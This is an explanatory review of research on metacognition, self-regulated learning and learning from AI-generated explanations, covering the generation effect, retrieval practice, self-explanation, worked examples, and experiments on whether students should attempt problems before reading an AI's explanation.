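# Metacognition and self-regulated learning with generative AI: does letting AI do the explaining weaken or strengthen student reasoning?

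## Metacognition, self-regulated learning and who does the explaining

Metacognition is knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. A student uses it when she notices halfway down a page that she has stopped following, and goes back. Self-regulated learning is the wider practice built on it, which includes setting goals, planning, monitoring progress, persisting and adjusting. Psychologists have studied metacognition since the 1970s and self-regulated learning since the 1980s. The subject matters more in practice now that students can get an explanation of almost anything in seconds from generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes fluent text on request. Lodge and Loble (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* that nearly 80 percent of Australian students report using AI. Researchers disagree about what happens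 to students' own reasoning when a chatbot does the explaining.

Suppose Hanna, a sixteen-year-old student, is working on a homework problem. A bag holds three red marbles and two blue ones, and she draws two without putting the first one back. What is the chance that both are red?

The answer is 3/10. The explanation is that the first marble is red with probability 3/5, that removing it leaves two reds among four marbles, so the second is red with probability 2/4, and that multiplying the fractions gives 3/10. Someone also has to judge whether an explanation is right, which is easy to overlook. Suppose Hanna reads a clearly written paragraph that gives the answer as 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation assumes the first marble was put back in the bag. To catch that mistake, Hanna has to check the paragraph against the problem.

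A chatbot can take over any of these jobs without the others. Hanna can ask for the number alone, or for the steps, or she can paste in her own working and ask whether it holds up. She can also do the judging herself, by asking the chatbot for a solution and looking for mistakes in it. These all count as "using AI for homework", but they leave her with very different amounts of thinking to do. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests to an AI assistant by how much work they hand over: guidance on how to start, an intermediate result, or the complete answer. Earlier research on help-seeking drew a similar line between asking for just enough help to carry on alone and asking someone else to finish the job. With a chatbot, a student who asks for a little help may still get the whole solution, because chatbots tend to supply it unasked. Maier and colleagues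 had to write special instructions to stop theirs from doing so.

### Monitoring, control and the study cycle

The developmental psychologist John Flavell brought the word metacognition into use in the 1970s. He used it partly to mean what people know about their own thinking. Hanna may know, for example, that she mixes up problems with and without replacement, and that drawing the bag helps her. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, described how people put such knowledge to work. They split thinking into an object level, where Hanna solves the marble problem, and a meta-level, where she keeps track of how the solving is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which starts, continues or stops an activity. They compared monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Hanna is monitoring when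 she senses that the second fraction looks odd, and exercising control when she decides to reread the question. She could also monitor without control, by noticing the oddness and handing in the sheet anyway.

In Nelson and Narens's account of studying, a learner decides how well she needs to know something, judges after each attempt how well she knows it now, and stops when the judgement reaches the target. The decision to stop therefore depends on a judgement that can be badly wrong. In one experiment, college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall everything on a coming test, and could take as long as they liked. They recalled 49 percent. Each item got only one study session, so the result may not apply to students who revise over several evenings, but the error is large. Nelson and Narens suggested that one cause is that people judge while the material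 is still in short-term memory and mistake this for lasting knowledge. Their early data indicated that predictions improve when people wait a little before judging.

It is hard for Hanna to judge whether she has understood an explanation on a screen while its steps are still in view. Fluent wording makes this harder. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry notes that people rely on ease of processing because it often goes along with being correct, but that in hurried reasoning it creates an illusion of correctness. Lodge and Loble apply this to chatbots, whose text is articulate and confident whether or not it is true.

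Self-regulated learning repeats the same loop over days. Zimmerman (2002), in *Becoming a Self-Regulated Learner*, divides it into a cycle of three phases. In *forethought*, Hanna sets a specific short-term goal, such as solving five marble problems without notes by Thursday, and picks a method. In *performance*, she uses the method and tracks her progress. In *self-reflection*, she compares the result with a standard and decides what caused it. Her explanation shapes the next round of forethought, because blaming three wrong answers on her strategy gives her a reason to try another, while blaming them on a lack of mathematical ability gives her a reason to give up.

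Zimmerman gives the example of Tracy, who has a mathematics exam in two weeks. She sets no goal beyond doing her best, plans no study time, crams for a few hours, cannot tell how prepared she is, and blames her difficulties on a lack of ability. Zimmerman argues that she lacks a set of learnable processes, not a trait. Two decades before ChatGPT, he also warned teachers that even if they could accommodate every student's limitations at every moment, their help could undermine students' capacity to regulate their own learning. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) argues similarly that learners plan and monitor less when an AI coding assistant will do it for them.

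### Offloading, and two rival predictions

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define cognitive offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, for example by tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder.

Cognitive offloading is often sensible. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, participants could save some of the material they had to remember. They saved the hardest items and remembered more as a result, and their confidence in their own memory predicted when they would use what they had saved. So offloading is a metacognitive decision that depends on accurate self-assessment, because someone who wrongly believes she will remember something won't write it down.

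Another reason to offload is that working memory, which handles new information, may hold as few as four new elements at once. Lodge and Loble, who build on cognitive load theory, therefore distinguish the difficulty of the material itself from difficulty caused by things around it, such as a confusing worksheet. They argue that offloading the surrounding difficulty helps, since a student who lets software check her grammar can attend to the structure of her argument, but that students who offload the difficulty of the material itself miss the learning.

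This distinction is useful but hard to apply, because the same act can fall on either side of it. If Hanna's homework is about probability, she can use a calculator to multiply the fractions without missing any of the practice she was meant to get. If the homework is about multiplying fractions, the calculator replaces that practice. An explanation seems to be a borderline case, because it can clear up her confusion but can also be exactly what the exercise was meant to make her work out herself.

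The literature contains two rival predictions about offloading. Lodge and Loble frame them as a question of whether it frees students for higher-order thinking or prevents them from building the knowledge that such thinking needs.

The optimistic prediction is that AI explanations free effort for reflection. Instead of spending twenty minutes stuck, Hanna would read a correct explanation and use the attention she saved to ask why the denominator fell from five to four, work out what would change if she put the marble back, and try a version with three draws. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) mostly raises concerns about AI in education, but it accepts that offloading supports learning when it frees resources for deeper reflection.

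The pessimistic prediction is that AI explanations replace the effort that produces learning. On this view, Hanna remembers the idea by working out why the denominator drops, and only reading that it drops would leave a weaker memory. Laboratory work on the generation effect (people usually remember better what they produce than what they read) and on desirable difficulties (conditions that slow practice but improve later memory) supports this prediction. Lodge and Loble add that a student who never builds explanations would also become worse at checking them, because spotting a flaw in a fluent explanation depends almost entirely on knowing the subject. They allow that some self-monitoring needs little subject knowledge, since even a complete novice can recognise that she is a novice or that she is stuck.

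Both sides agree that the chatbot reduces effort on the task. They disagree about where the saved effort goes, and about whether building the steps oneself has a value that careful reading lacks. There are grounds for pessimism about where the effort goes. According to *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, students often take effort as a sign that they are learning badly, and so prefer activities that feel easy. Lodge and Loble emphasize the student's goal, which may be to understand the concept or just to finish the task. They cite an analysis of 1,445 AI-assisted writing sessions in which work improved when writers actively modified the AI's text and got worse when they passively accepted it. But the writers chose for themselves whether to edit or accept the text, and better writers may simply edit more.

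Alternatively, each prediction may hold for some ways of using the tool. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) interprets existing research as showing that programmers and students who delegated their work entirely to AI lost conceptual understanding, while some other ways of using it preserved that understanding. People choose how they use the tool, so here too the comparison may partly reflect who chooses each way.

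### Telling learning apart from good work

Suppose Hanna also writes a history essay with a chatbot, and it is better than her last one. The improvement does not show that the chatbot helped her learn, because the grade measures what she and the chatbot produced together that evening. The essay would look much the same whether she learned a great deal from the exchange or pasted in paragraphs she could not defend.

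The distinction between performance and learning is older than AI. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define *performance* as what can be observed during or just after practice, and *learning* as relatively permanent changes that support later memory and use. Each can occur without the other. In a 1930 experiment, rats wandered a maze for ten days without a reward and seemed to improve little. When the experimenters put food at the end on the eleventh day, the rats' errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had always found food there. They had been learning the maze but had no reason to show it. Conversely, a student who crams for a test may perform well and forget everything a month later. Soderstrom and Bjork also review evidence that learners mistake smooth practice for learning.

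Research on AI in education has often confused performance with learning. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) point to a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 69 studies to estimate the effect of ChatGPT and similar tools on student learning. It reported a large gain in academic performance, which Yan and colleagues think probably reflects immediate success on the task. They contrast it with a study in which AI help improved the feedback that undergraduates gave one another, but the improvement shrank when the researchers took the help away.

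Researchers therefore need several measures. *Assisted performance* is the quality of the work done while the AI is available, such as Hanna's essay. An *unaided test* is one she takes without AI, either straight afterwards or after a delay. An immediate test may measure little more than her memory of text she read ten minutes ago. A delayed test comes closer to measuring what Pan and Bjork (2020) call retention, the maintenance of knowledge over weeks, months or years, but students drop out and study on their own in between. *Transfer* is using what one learned on a problem of a different form. If Hanna can solve the marble problem but not one where a teacher picks two class representatives at random from three girls and two boys, her learning has not transferred to the new problem.

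Practice scores and unaided test scores can diverge, as an experiment by Maier and colleagues shows. Adults in the UK practised fraction arithmetic with or without an AI assistant, then solved six new problems without AI. During practice, the group with the plain assistant got 77 percent right, against 68 percent for the group without one. On the unaided test, those groups scored 62 and 65 percent respectively.

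To compare such gaps across studies with different tests, researchers convert them into an *effect size*, the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 58th. That is modest for one student but worthwhile across a school system. The practice advantage in the fractions experiment was roughly a third of an SD, enough to move the same student to about the 63rd percentile. The test showed no sign that this advantage lasted. The deficit there was about a tenth of an SD and was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. Maier and colleagues chose their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, so the study could have missed a small harm, or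 there may have been none.

The remaining measure is *calibration*, how closely a learner's judgement of what she knows matches her test score. Maier and colleagues measured it by asking people, just before the test, how many of the six problems they would solve, and subtracting that prediction from the result. Researchers can also ask for a confidence rating after every answer and check whether the ratings are higher on the correct ones, which measures *metacognitive sensitivity*. This is separate from calibration, because a student may be far too optimistic overall and still know which of her answers are more likely to be wrong.

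AI can make people judge their own performance less accurately even while it raises their scores. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. Participants scored about three points higher than an earlier sample who had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by four. Those who knew more about the technology were more confident and judged themselves less accurately. The pattern held in a second study of 452 people, who were paid for accurate self-assessment. In both studies, people were judging a score they had achieved with the chatbot's help. For Hanna, it would be more useful to know how many problems she expects to get right on Friday, when she won't have the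 chatbot.

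## Laboratory experiments on producing an answer and being given one

The pessimistic prediction that AI explanations replace the effort that produces learning rests on experiments psychologists ran long before chatbots. Most of these used word lists or short texts, which are much simpler than Hanna's homework but let the experimenters control exactly what each person read and had to produce.

### The generation effect

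Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested whether people remember a word better after coming up with it than after reading it. Some earlier researchers had let participants make up their own words, so any advantage might have come from people choosing words they found memorable. Slamecka and Graf made the answers predictable by giving students a card with a cue word and the first letter of the missing word, and telling them the rule that linked the two words. With the rule "synonym" and the card *rapid – f*, the student would say *fast*. Students in the reading group got the card *rapid – fast*. Everyone said both words aloud, so the groups differed only in who supplied the second word.

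In the first experiment, 24 psychology students each went through 100 cards with word pairs linked by one of five rules (synonym, opposite, rhyme, same category or simple association). Half the students generated the second word of each pair and half read it. Straight afterwards, they picked out the words they had generated or read from sets of three. The students who had generated the words recognised more of them and were more confident about the ones they got right. It made no difference whether they had four seconds per card or worked at their own pace, and the advantage was about as large for rhymes as for synonyms.

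Slamecka and Graf then tested whether the effect held under other conditions. It did when each student did both tasks, when half the students had no warning of a test, and when students had to recall the words on the test. In one of the recall experiments, students remembered 68 percent of the words they had generated and 61 percent of those they had read, averaged over five rounds of practice. In a recognition experiment with rhyming pairs such as *save – cave*, generating improved memory for the word the student had produced but not for the cue. Experiments on word pairs cannot show whether explanations work the same way. If they do, Hanna would remember the step she worked out herself but gain little on the rest of the paragraph.

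Slamecka and Graf could not fully explain their result. Extra rehearsal seemed an unlikely cause, because the readers saw the whole pair from the start and so had more time to rehearse it. They considered the idea that producing a word is itself an act of recall, which makes the word easier to recall again. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) later found evidence for two mechanisms working together. Generating a word seems to strengthen both memory for the word itself and the link between the word and its cue.

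Bertsch and colleagues (2007) pooled 86 studies and found that generating material rather than reading it improved memory by an average of 0.40 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) pooled 126 articles and found that people remembered, on average, 58 percent of what they had generated and 48 percent of what they had read. Larger studies found smaller gains, which can mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, but McCurdy and colleagues estimated that a gain of about 8 percentage points would remain after allowing for this.

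The gain was also larger when the same people both read and generated items (14 points) than when different people did each (7 points). Hirshman and Bjork had warned that people who do both tasks may pay more attention to the generated items at the expense of the others, which would make generating look better than it is. The 7-point figure is probably the better guide to a comparison between a class that uses chatbots for explanations and a class that doesn't.

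The meta-analysis also found that generating gave no advantage for meaningless letter strings, so it may work by drawing on knowledge the person already has. That would be a problem for education, where students are supposed to learn things they don't yet know. But generating can help with new material too. McCurdy and colleagues cite experiments in which students learned new facts better by guessing first, even when they guessed wrong, as long as someone then gave them the right answer. In *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition*, generating also helped people learn invented words once they had paired each one with an ordinary English noun.

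Harder generating tasks were no better than easy ones (gains of 17 and 18 points). This counts against the view that effort is what makes people learn, and it means that a chatbot could do much of the tedious work in a task without harming learning if the student still produced the part that matters. The gain was largest for numbers (21 points), mostly in tasks where people worked out a sum instead of reading the result. It was also larger on tests more than a day later (16 points) than on immediate ones (10 points), although only about one comparison in twenty used such a long delay.

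### Which difficulties are desirable

The UCLA psychologists Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork have a theory of why slower practice can leave people with better memories. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011), they distinguish a memory's *storage strength*, how firmly it is connected to other things the person knows, from its *retrieval strength*, how easily it comes to mind right now. In their account, performance during practice depends only on retrieval strength, so people can do well in practice while learning little.

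According to the theory, the easier something is to retrieve at the moment, the less storage strength a person gains by studying it again. Some forgetting therefore makes the next round of study more useful. While the chatbot's paragraph is still on her screen, Hanna can easily retrieve every step, so by this account rereading it would teach her almost nothing. She would gain more by closing the window and coming back the next day.

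This is why Bjork and Bjork recommend spacing out study sessions, mixing different kinds of problem, and testing oneself. In one experiment they describe, people learned formulas for the volumes of various solids, practising either one kind of solid at a time or different kinds mixed together. A week later, those who had mixed them solved 63 percent of new problems, while the others solved 20 percent. Learners don't necessarily notice such benefits. When people studied the styles of twelve painters, seeing the painters mixed together helped them recognise new works by the same artists, but most thought they had learned better from seeing one painter at a time.

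Bjork and Bjork stress that many difficulties are undesirable. A difficulty is *desirable* when it makes the learner do the kind of mental work that builds memory and understanding, such as recalling, comparing or generating, and when the learner knows enough to cope with it. They write that anyone who looks up an answer they could have generated is giving up "a powerful learning opportunity", so the loss depends largely on whether the learner could have generated it. Hanna can probably work out why the second fraction has a denominator of 4, but a classmate who has never met probability would be stuck.

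In a later article, *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, Bjork and Bjork (2020) add that a failed attempt can still be worthwhile if it brings relevant knowledge to mind, because this may make the next explanation more useful. They also address a weakness of the theory, which predicts nothing if researchers call a difficulty desirable only after it has helped. They endorse a proposal by the motor-learning researchers Hodges and Lohse for identifying desirable difficulties in advance. The difficulty should be relevant to the task, the learner should not already be doing it, and the learner should be able to overcome it. It is still hard to judge whether a particular student can overcome a difficulty at a particular time.

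### Recalling a text instead of rereading it

Retrieval practice, or studying by trying to recall the material, is the clearest case of a desirable difficulty. Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) point out that its benefits closely resemble the generation effect. In both, people produce something instead of reading it, but in retrieval practice they are recalling something they studied earlier.

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 120 undergraduates two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Students read each passage for seven minutes, then spent seven minutes rereading one and seven minutes writing down whatever they could remember of the other, without being corrected. On a test five minutes later, they remembered more of the passage they had reread (81 percent against 75), but after a week they remembered more of the one they had practised recalling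 (56 percent against 42).

In a second experiment, 180 students each studied one passage over four periods. Roediger and Karpicke varied how many periods the students spent reading the passage and how many they spent recalling it, then asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they would remember it in a week.

| Four periods of study | Times read through | Students' own prediction (1–7) | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
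|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who read the passage about fourteen times were the most confident and remembered the least. They would have been right about a test five minutes later, so they seem to have wrongly assumed that what came easily at the time would last. Nelson and Narens suspected the same mistake in students who stopped studying too soon.

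In the second experiment, recall periods lasted ten minutes and reading periods only five, so the students who mostly recalled also spent more time on the passage. The first experiment gave both activities equal time and found the same reversal, so extra time cannot fully explain it. A more serious limitation is that in both experiments students practised and were tested on the same task, writing down what they remembered. The results therefore do not show that recalling a passage helps people reason about it or solve a new problem with it. The meta-analysis *The effect of testing versus restudy on retention* (2014) found that practice tests help more when people have to recall an answer than when they only have to recognise it. Reading a chatbot's explanation and thinking "yes, that's right" is closer to recognition.

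If students predict so badly which method works, they will tend to choose the wrong one. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) conclude that people often have a faulty mental model of how they learn, which leads them to misjudge and then mismanage their learning. Telling students about the evidence may not be enough. Bjork and Bjork (2020) admit they once thought, somewhat naively, that showing people the benefits of desirable difficulties would get them to change their habits.

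### Explaining to oneself

Remembering a word or passage differs from understanding why something is true. The research closest to Hanna's situation is on self-explanation, in which a learner explains to herself why a step or statement is correct.

Michelene Chi and colleagues began this line of work in 1989 by asking a handful of university students to think aloud while they studied worked-out physics examples. The students who later solved more problems had explained more of the steps to themselves, for instance by working out why a particular force appeared in an equation. They had also noticed more often when they did not understand something. This finding ties self-explanation to metacognition, because trying to explain a step is a good way to find out whether one understands it. But it doesn't show that explaining caused the better results, since being stronger at physics may have led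 those students to explain more.

In 1994, Chi and colleagues had 24 eighth-grade students study a text on the human circulatory system. They prompted fourteen of the students to explain each sentence to themselves and had the other ten read the text twice. From pretest to posttest, the students who explained improved by 32 percentage points and the others by 22. With so few students, the size of the difference is uncertain, but later experiments mostly agree that explaining to oneself helps. Bisra and colleagues combined 64 research reports in 2018 and found that prompting people to explain to themselves raised their learning by 0.55 SD on average, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 71st. The advantage was smaller, but still present, when the comparison group received a ready-made explanation.

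Chen's *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* lists three reasons for caution about self-explanation that researchers have met repeatedly: it takes time, the quality of the explanations varies widely, and the benefit may disappear if the comparison group spends the same amount of time on extra practice problems. The last is the most serious for a teacher, who has a fixed number of lessons. If ten minutes of explaining teaches no more than ten minutes of practice, self-explanation has no special value, although practice is also work students do themselves.

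In 2006, Schworm and Renkl tested how prompts to self-explain and written explanations affect learning, separately and together. Eighty student teachers used computer-based examples to learn how to design teaching materials. Some got prompts to explain the examples to themselves, some got written explanations, some got both and some got neither. Prompts alone and written explanations alone each led to more learning than neither, and prompts alone led to the most. Students who got both explained less for themselves than those who got only prompts, and learned less as a result.

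Wittwer and Renkl later pooled studies of what happens when teachers or software add explanations to worked examples. They found an average benefit of only about 0.16 SD, and the explanations were not clearly better than alternatives such as prompting students to explain. Supplied explanations usually help somewhat, but students tend to use them in place of their own, which would be better for them. The explanations in these studies were fixed text, whereas a chatbot can answer follow-up questions. That might leave a student with more thinking to do, or with less if she asks it every question she might have answered herself.

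### When being shown is better

Research on *worked examples*, problems printed with their full solutions, contradicts the idea that students should always work things out alone, though the experiments so far may suggest it.

In 1985 Sweller and Cooper taught students to solve algebra equations. Some students solved a long series of problems. Others got the problems in pairs, studying a worked solution to the first and solving the second themselves. The students who studied examples finished the practice faster. They were also faster and made fewer mistakes on test problems of the same kind, but not on problems with a different structure.

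Sweller's explanation relies on the limits of working memory. A beginner who doesn't know the method has to search for it. She compares where she is with where she wants to be, tries a move, and keeps track of the moves she has tried. This may get her to the answer, but it leaves little attention for noticing what kind of problem it is and why the solution works. With the solution in front of her, she can attend to both. On this view, the effort of searching doesn't teach her the method.

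The advantage of worked examples does not last as students improve. In 2001 Kalyuga and colleagues reported experiments with trade apprentices learning to program industrial control circuits. The apprentices learned more from worked examples at first, but this advantage shrank as they gained experience, and eventually they learned more by solving problems. Kalyuga and colleagues call this the *expertise reversal effect*. They think an explanation that a beginner needs becomes a burden once she knows the material, because she has to read it and match it against what she already knows, for no benefit.

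This can be reconciled with the generation effect. Slamecka and Graf's students already knew the word *fast* and made very few errors in producing the answers. Roediger and Karpicke's students had all read the passage before they tried to recall it, and could recall about 70 percent of it at the first attempt. Sweller's beginners, by contrast, were trying to produce a method they had never learned. Bjork and Bjork's condition that the learner must be equipped to succeed would predict success in the first two cases and failure in the third.

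Worked examples can also involve active learning. Sweller and Cooper's students had to solve a similar problem straight after each example, which gave them a reason to study it carefully and an immediate check on whether they had understood. Chi's better physics students also studied worked examples, and they explained more than the weaker students did. A student who copies a chatbot's homework solution and moves on to the next question has the example without the follow-up problem or the explaining.

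Supporters of worked examples would give beginners full solutions first and withdraw them gradually, while someone who took the results on guessing seriously would have them attempt the problem first, even badly, and explain it afterwards. The evidence that failed attempts help comes mainly from facts and word pairs, where a wrong guess takes a few seconds. A failed attempt at a long algebra problem can take up most of a lesson and may leave a beginner with only a wrong method.

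### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven faced this problem when designing tutoring software. Their Cognitive Tutors, which long predate today's chatbots, follow a student through each step of a mathematics problem, mark the step right or wrong, and give hints on request. The designers had to decide how much to tell the student and when, a problem they named the *assistance dilemma* in 2007. Giving students information saves time and prevents errors, but it can take away the thinking that would have taught them something. If the information is withheld, students have to do that thinking themselves and may flounder, practise mistakes or give up.

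Compromising on "some help" doesn't solve the dilemma, because the right amount depends on the student, the step and the kind of knowledge. Drawing on Koedinger's later work, Chen distinguishes knowledge that students have to make sense of, which benefits from explaining, from routine skills, which benefit from practice. Hanna would gain by explaining why the marbles' probabilities change, but once she knows how to multiply 3/5 by 2/4, she would probably gain little from writing a paragraph about it.

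Students can also get around a careful design. Cognitive Tutors typically gave hints in stages, from a vague reminder to the answer itself, and Aleven and Koedinger saw students click quickly through the early hints to reach the last one. Getting the answer is even easier with a chatbot, which tends to skip the early hints and leaves students to decide how much help they need.

### What to expect from AI explanations

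Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, registered some of the predictions that follow from these results before running an experiment with undergraduates. Based on the generation effect, they predicted that students allowed to use AI while learning a new topic would write better essays at the time but score lower on a test straight afterwards, and would do worse on both an essay and a test a week later. They acknowledged that the theory could also support the opposite prediction. A student who asks the AI for feedback on her own argument may be doing more thinking than she would alone.

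The laboratory evidence suggests that results should depend heavily on when students are tested. If reading a chatbot's explanation is like rereading a passage, students who read one could match or beat students who produced their own on a test five minutes later and still fall behind within a week. An experiment with only an immediate test could then miss the harm or even report a benefit. The students who read the explanation would also probably overestimate how well they would do.

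AI explanations should help beginners most, because they cannot yet produce the explanation themselves, and should do the most harm to students who could have produced it with some effort. An average over a mixed class might therefore show no difference, even if the chatbot helped some students and held others back. This is hard to test well because it requires a good measure of each student's prior knowledge and enough students at each level.

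A third set of predictions concerns when and how students use the explanation. Reading it after attempting the problem should generally work better than reading it before, if the student knows enough to make a real attempt. Asking students to explain the solution in their own words should recover some of what they lose by reading an explanation instead of producing one, but much less if they can still see the chatbot's version and paraphrase it.

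The effect of having students check an AI's explanation for mistakes is harder to predict. Most of the experiments here compared producing an answer with reading a correct one, and checking involves some of both. Research on learning from incorrect examples is more directly relevant. If Slamecka and Graf's finding about the cue words carries over, though, a student who spots that 9/25 assumes the marble went back in the bag should remember her objection better, but remember the lines she merely read no better than a student who only read the explanation.

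## AI explanations shown before or after the student's own attempt

If trying a problem prepares a student to learn from its explanation, a chatbot's explanation should help more after an attempt than before one. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and about 1,200 adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They preregistered their plan before collecting data. The paper appeared at a conference on AI in education in 2025.

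### Trying first or seeing the answer first

Each participant worked through two practice problems in the style of the SAT, the American college admission test. After a one-minute break, they solved two new but similar problems without help.

The experiment had six groups of about 200 people each. About half the participants had to attempt each practice problem before seeing the correct answer, while the rest saw the answer first. Within each half, one group got only the answer, one also got GPT-4's default explanation, and one also got an explanation from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a tutor.

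One type of problem asked for the average speed of a trip with several legs. Suppose Hanna is told that a car drives to a town at 30 miles an hour and returns by the same road at 50. She might answer 40, which is wrong because the car spends longer on the slow leg. Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, said in a talk about the experiment that the default explanation of a sample problem was a correct but "rather esoteric" formula to memorise. The customised GPT-4 had instructions to make up convenient values for unknown numbers instead. If Hanna supposes that the town is 150 miles away, the drive out takes five hours and the drive back three, so the car averages 37.5 miles an hour over the 300 miles.

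People who attempted the problem before reading an explanation did best on the test. Their accuracy was more than 10 percent higher than that of people who read an explanation before their attempt, according to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, a company blog post that describes the experiment in detail. Among people who saw only the answers, those who tried first also scored better.

With roughly 400 test answers per group, chance could easily shift a group's score by five points or more in either direction, so small differences between single groups are weak evidence of a real effect. Kumar and colleagues found that explanations also helped people who read them before their attempt, but less than they helped people who tried first. Customising GPT-4 seemed to add a small benefit, but Hofman called this evidence only "directional".

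The attempt and the explanation seem to have worked together, since people who attempted a problem and then saw only the right answer benefited less than people who attempted it and then read why. If Hanna answers 40 and learns that the answer is 37.5, she knows she made a mistake but may not know what it was. If she reads the explanation without trying first, she may agree with it and never find out that her own instinct was to average the two speeds. This result fits the research on guessing before seeing the answer better than it fits the original generation effect, where people could already produce the word they needed.

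EdTech Evolved reports that 51 percent of people who saw default explanations used their strategies on the test, as did 47 percent of those who saw customised ones. Among people who had seen only answers, 72 percent guessed or used a strategy GPT-4 had not recommended. So explanations improved scores at least partly by teaching a method, although about half of the people who read one didn't use its method.

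Kumar and colleagues' comparison of the two orders has limited generality. Participants who saw the answer first then attempted the same problem, so they had little reason to work it out. Sweller and Cooper's students, by contrast, had to solve a different problem after each worked example. Students who read a chatbot's solution and then tackle a new problem might do better than Kumar and colleagues' answer-first groups, but the experiment did not test whether they would do as well as students who tried first.

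Kumar and colleagues' experiment shows that an AI explanation after an attempt is better than the answer alone, which is a low bar. No participant had to explain anything, so the experiment leaves open whether the AI's explanation is better than the student's own. Schworm and Renkl's experiment suggests that it may not be.

The participants were paid adults answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers thought some of them had found ways to game the format. All the researchers worked or interned at Microsoft, which sells AI products. The one-minute break is a bigger problem for interpreting the scores, because the group that did best after one minute might not do best later. Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders were ahead after five minutes but behind after a week. A longer delay might well favour trying first, but this experiment didn't include one.

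### Explanations with mistakes in them

GPT-4 made mistakes in mathematics, and reading a wrong explanation after attempting a problem might leave a student worse off than reading nothing. In a second preregistered experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested explanations that contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. Participants who read them learned more than those who saw only the correct answer, but less than those who read correct explanations.

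This makes sense if people mainly learn the method from an explanation. Suppose a chatbot tells Hanna that the chance of drawing two red marbles is 3/5 × 2/4 = 7/20. The multiplication is wrong, but the explanation still shows her that the second fraction changes once a marble is removed. The explanation that gives 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25 has correct arithmetic but the wrong method. Kumar and colleagues concluded only that certain types of error may do less damage than people had thought, and it would be a mistake to extend this to errors in method.

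Participants also had more protection than a student at home. A later paper, *Beyond the AI Tutor* (Kumar, Vincentius and Mu, 2026), attributes this kind of result to faulty explanations "with subsequent correction". Hanna would get no correction unless she checked the answer elsewhere.

Flawed explanations might also help because learners benefit from looking for the flaw. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to receive AI feedback on twelve mathematics problems with errors in none, half or all of it, or to receive no feedback. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) cites that trial as showing that even faulty feedback can improve learning by prompting people to detect errors. If that is how people learn, the benefit depends on whether they notice the error, whereas overlooking an arithmetic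 slip matters little if they learn from a method that is still correct.

### Writing a hint before seeing the AI's

Singh and colleagues tried the attempt-first design in an online graduate course in data manipulation at the University of Michigan in September 2023. Students compared a faulty program with a correct one (their own, if they had solved the problem) and wrote a hint to help the faulty program's author fix it without giving away the solution. To write a good hint, a student has to find the mistake, identify the misunderstanding behind it and explain how to correct it.

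Singh and colleagues randomly assigned 97 students to three versions of the task. One group wrote hints alone. A second could click a button at any time to see a hint by GPT-4. A third, the *deferred assistance* group, wrote a hint, then saw GPT-4's hint for the same program and revised their own. The researchers deliberately used GPT-4 hints of uneven quality and warned students that these might be wrong or incomplete. They scored none of the 25 hints as perfect.

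| | Wrote alone | AI hint on request | Wrote first, then saw AI hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints that found none of the mistakes | 45% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median time on the task, first week | 11 min | 12 min | 28 min |
| Median time on the task, second week | 10 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Average score on the final test (out of 10) | 5.70 | 4.75 | 5.67 |

The deferred group wrote the best hints. On a seven-point scale, their hints scored about 1.1 points higher than those of students who worked alone, and the on-request group's scored about 0.75 higher, so the gap between the two groups with AI help was small. The deferred group's scores are for hints that students revised after reading GPT-4's, so they measure assisted performance and are weak evidence of how well a student would find the mistake in the next program alone. The deferred group also spent more than twice as long on the first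 week's task, and Singh and colleagues did not separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of the design.

On the unaided test at the end of the course, students who could ask for the AI's hint whenever they liked scored about half an SD below the other two groups, a considerable difference but not a statistically significant one. The results cover only 55 students, after the researchers matched the groups on prior knowledge. Many students had skipped the test because a misprint in the syllabus made it look optional, and only 15 of the 28 students in the deferred group took it. The hint-writing was also a small part of a four-week course. The scores are consistent with the idea that trying first protects learning, but almost as consistent with chance. There was also no sign that the deferred group learned more than students who never saw an AI hint.

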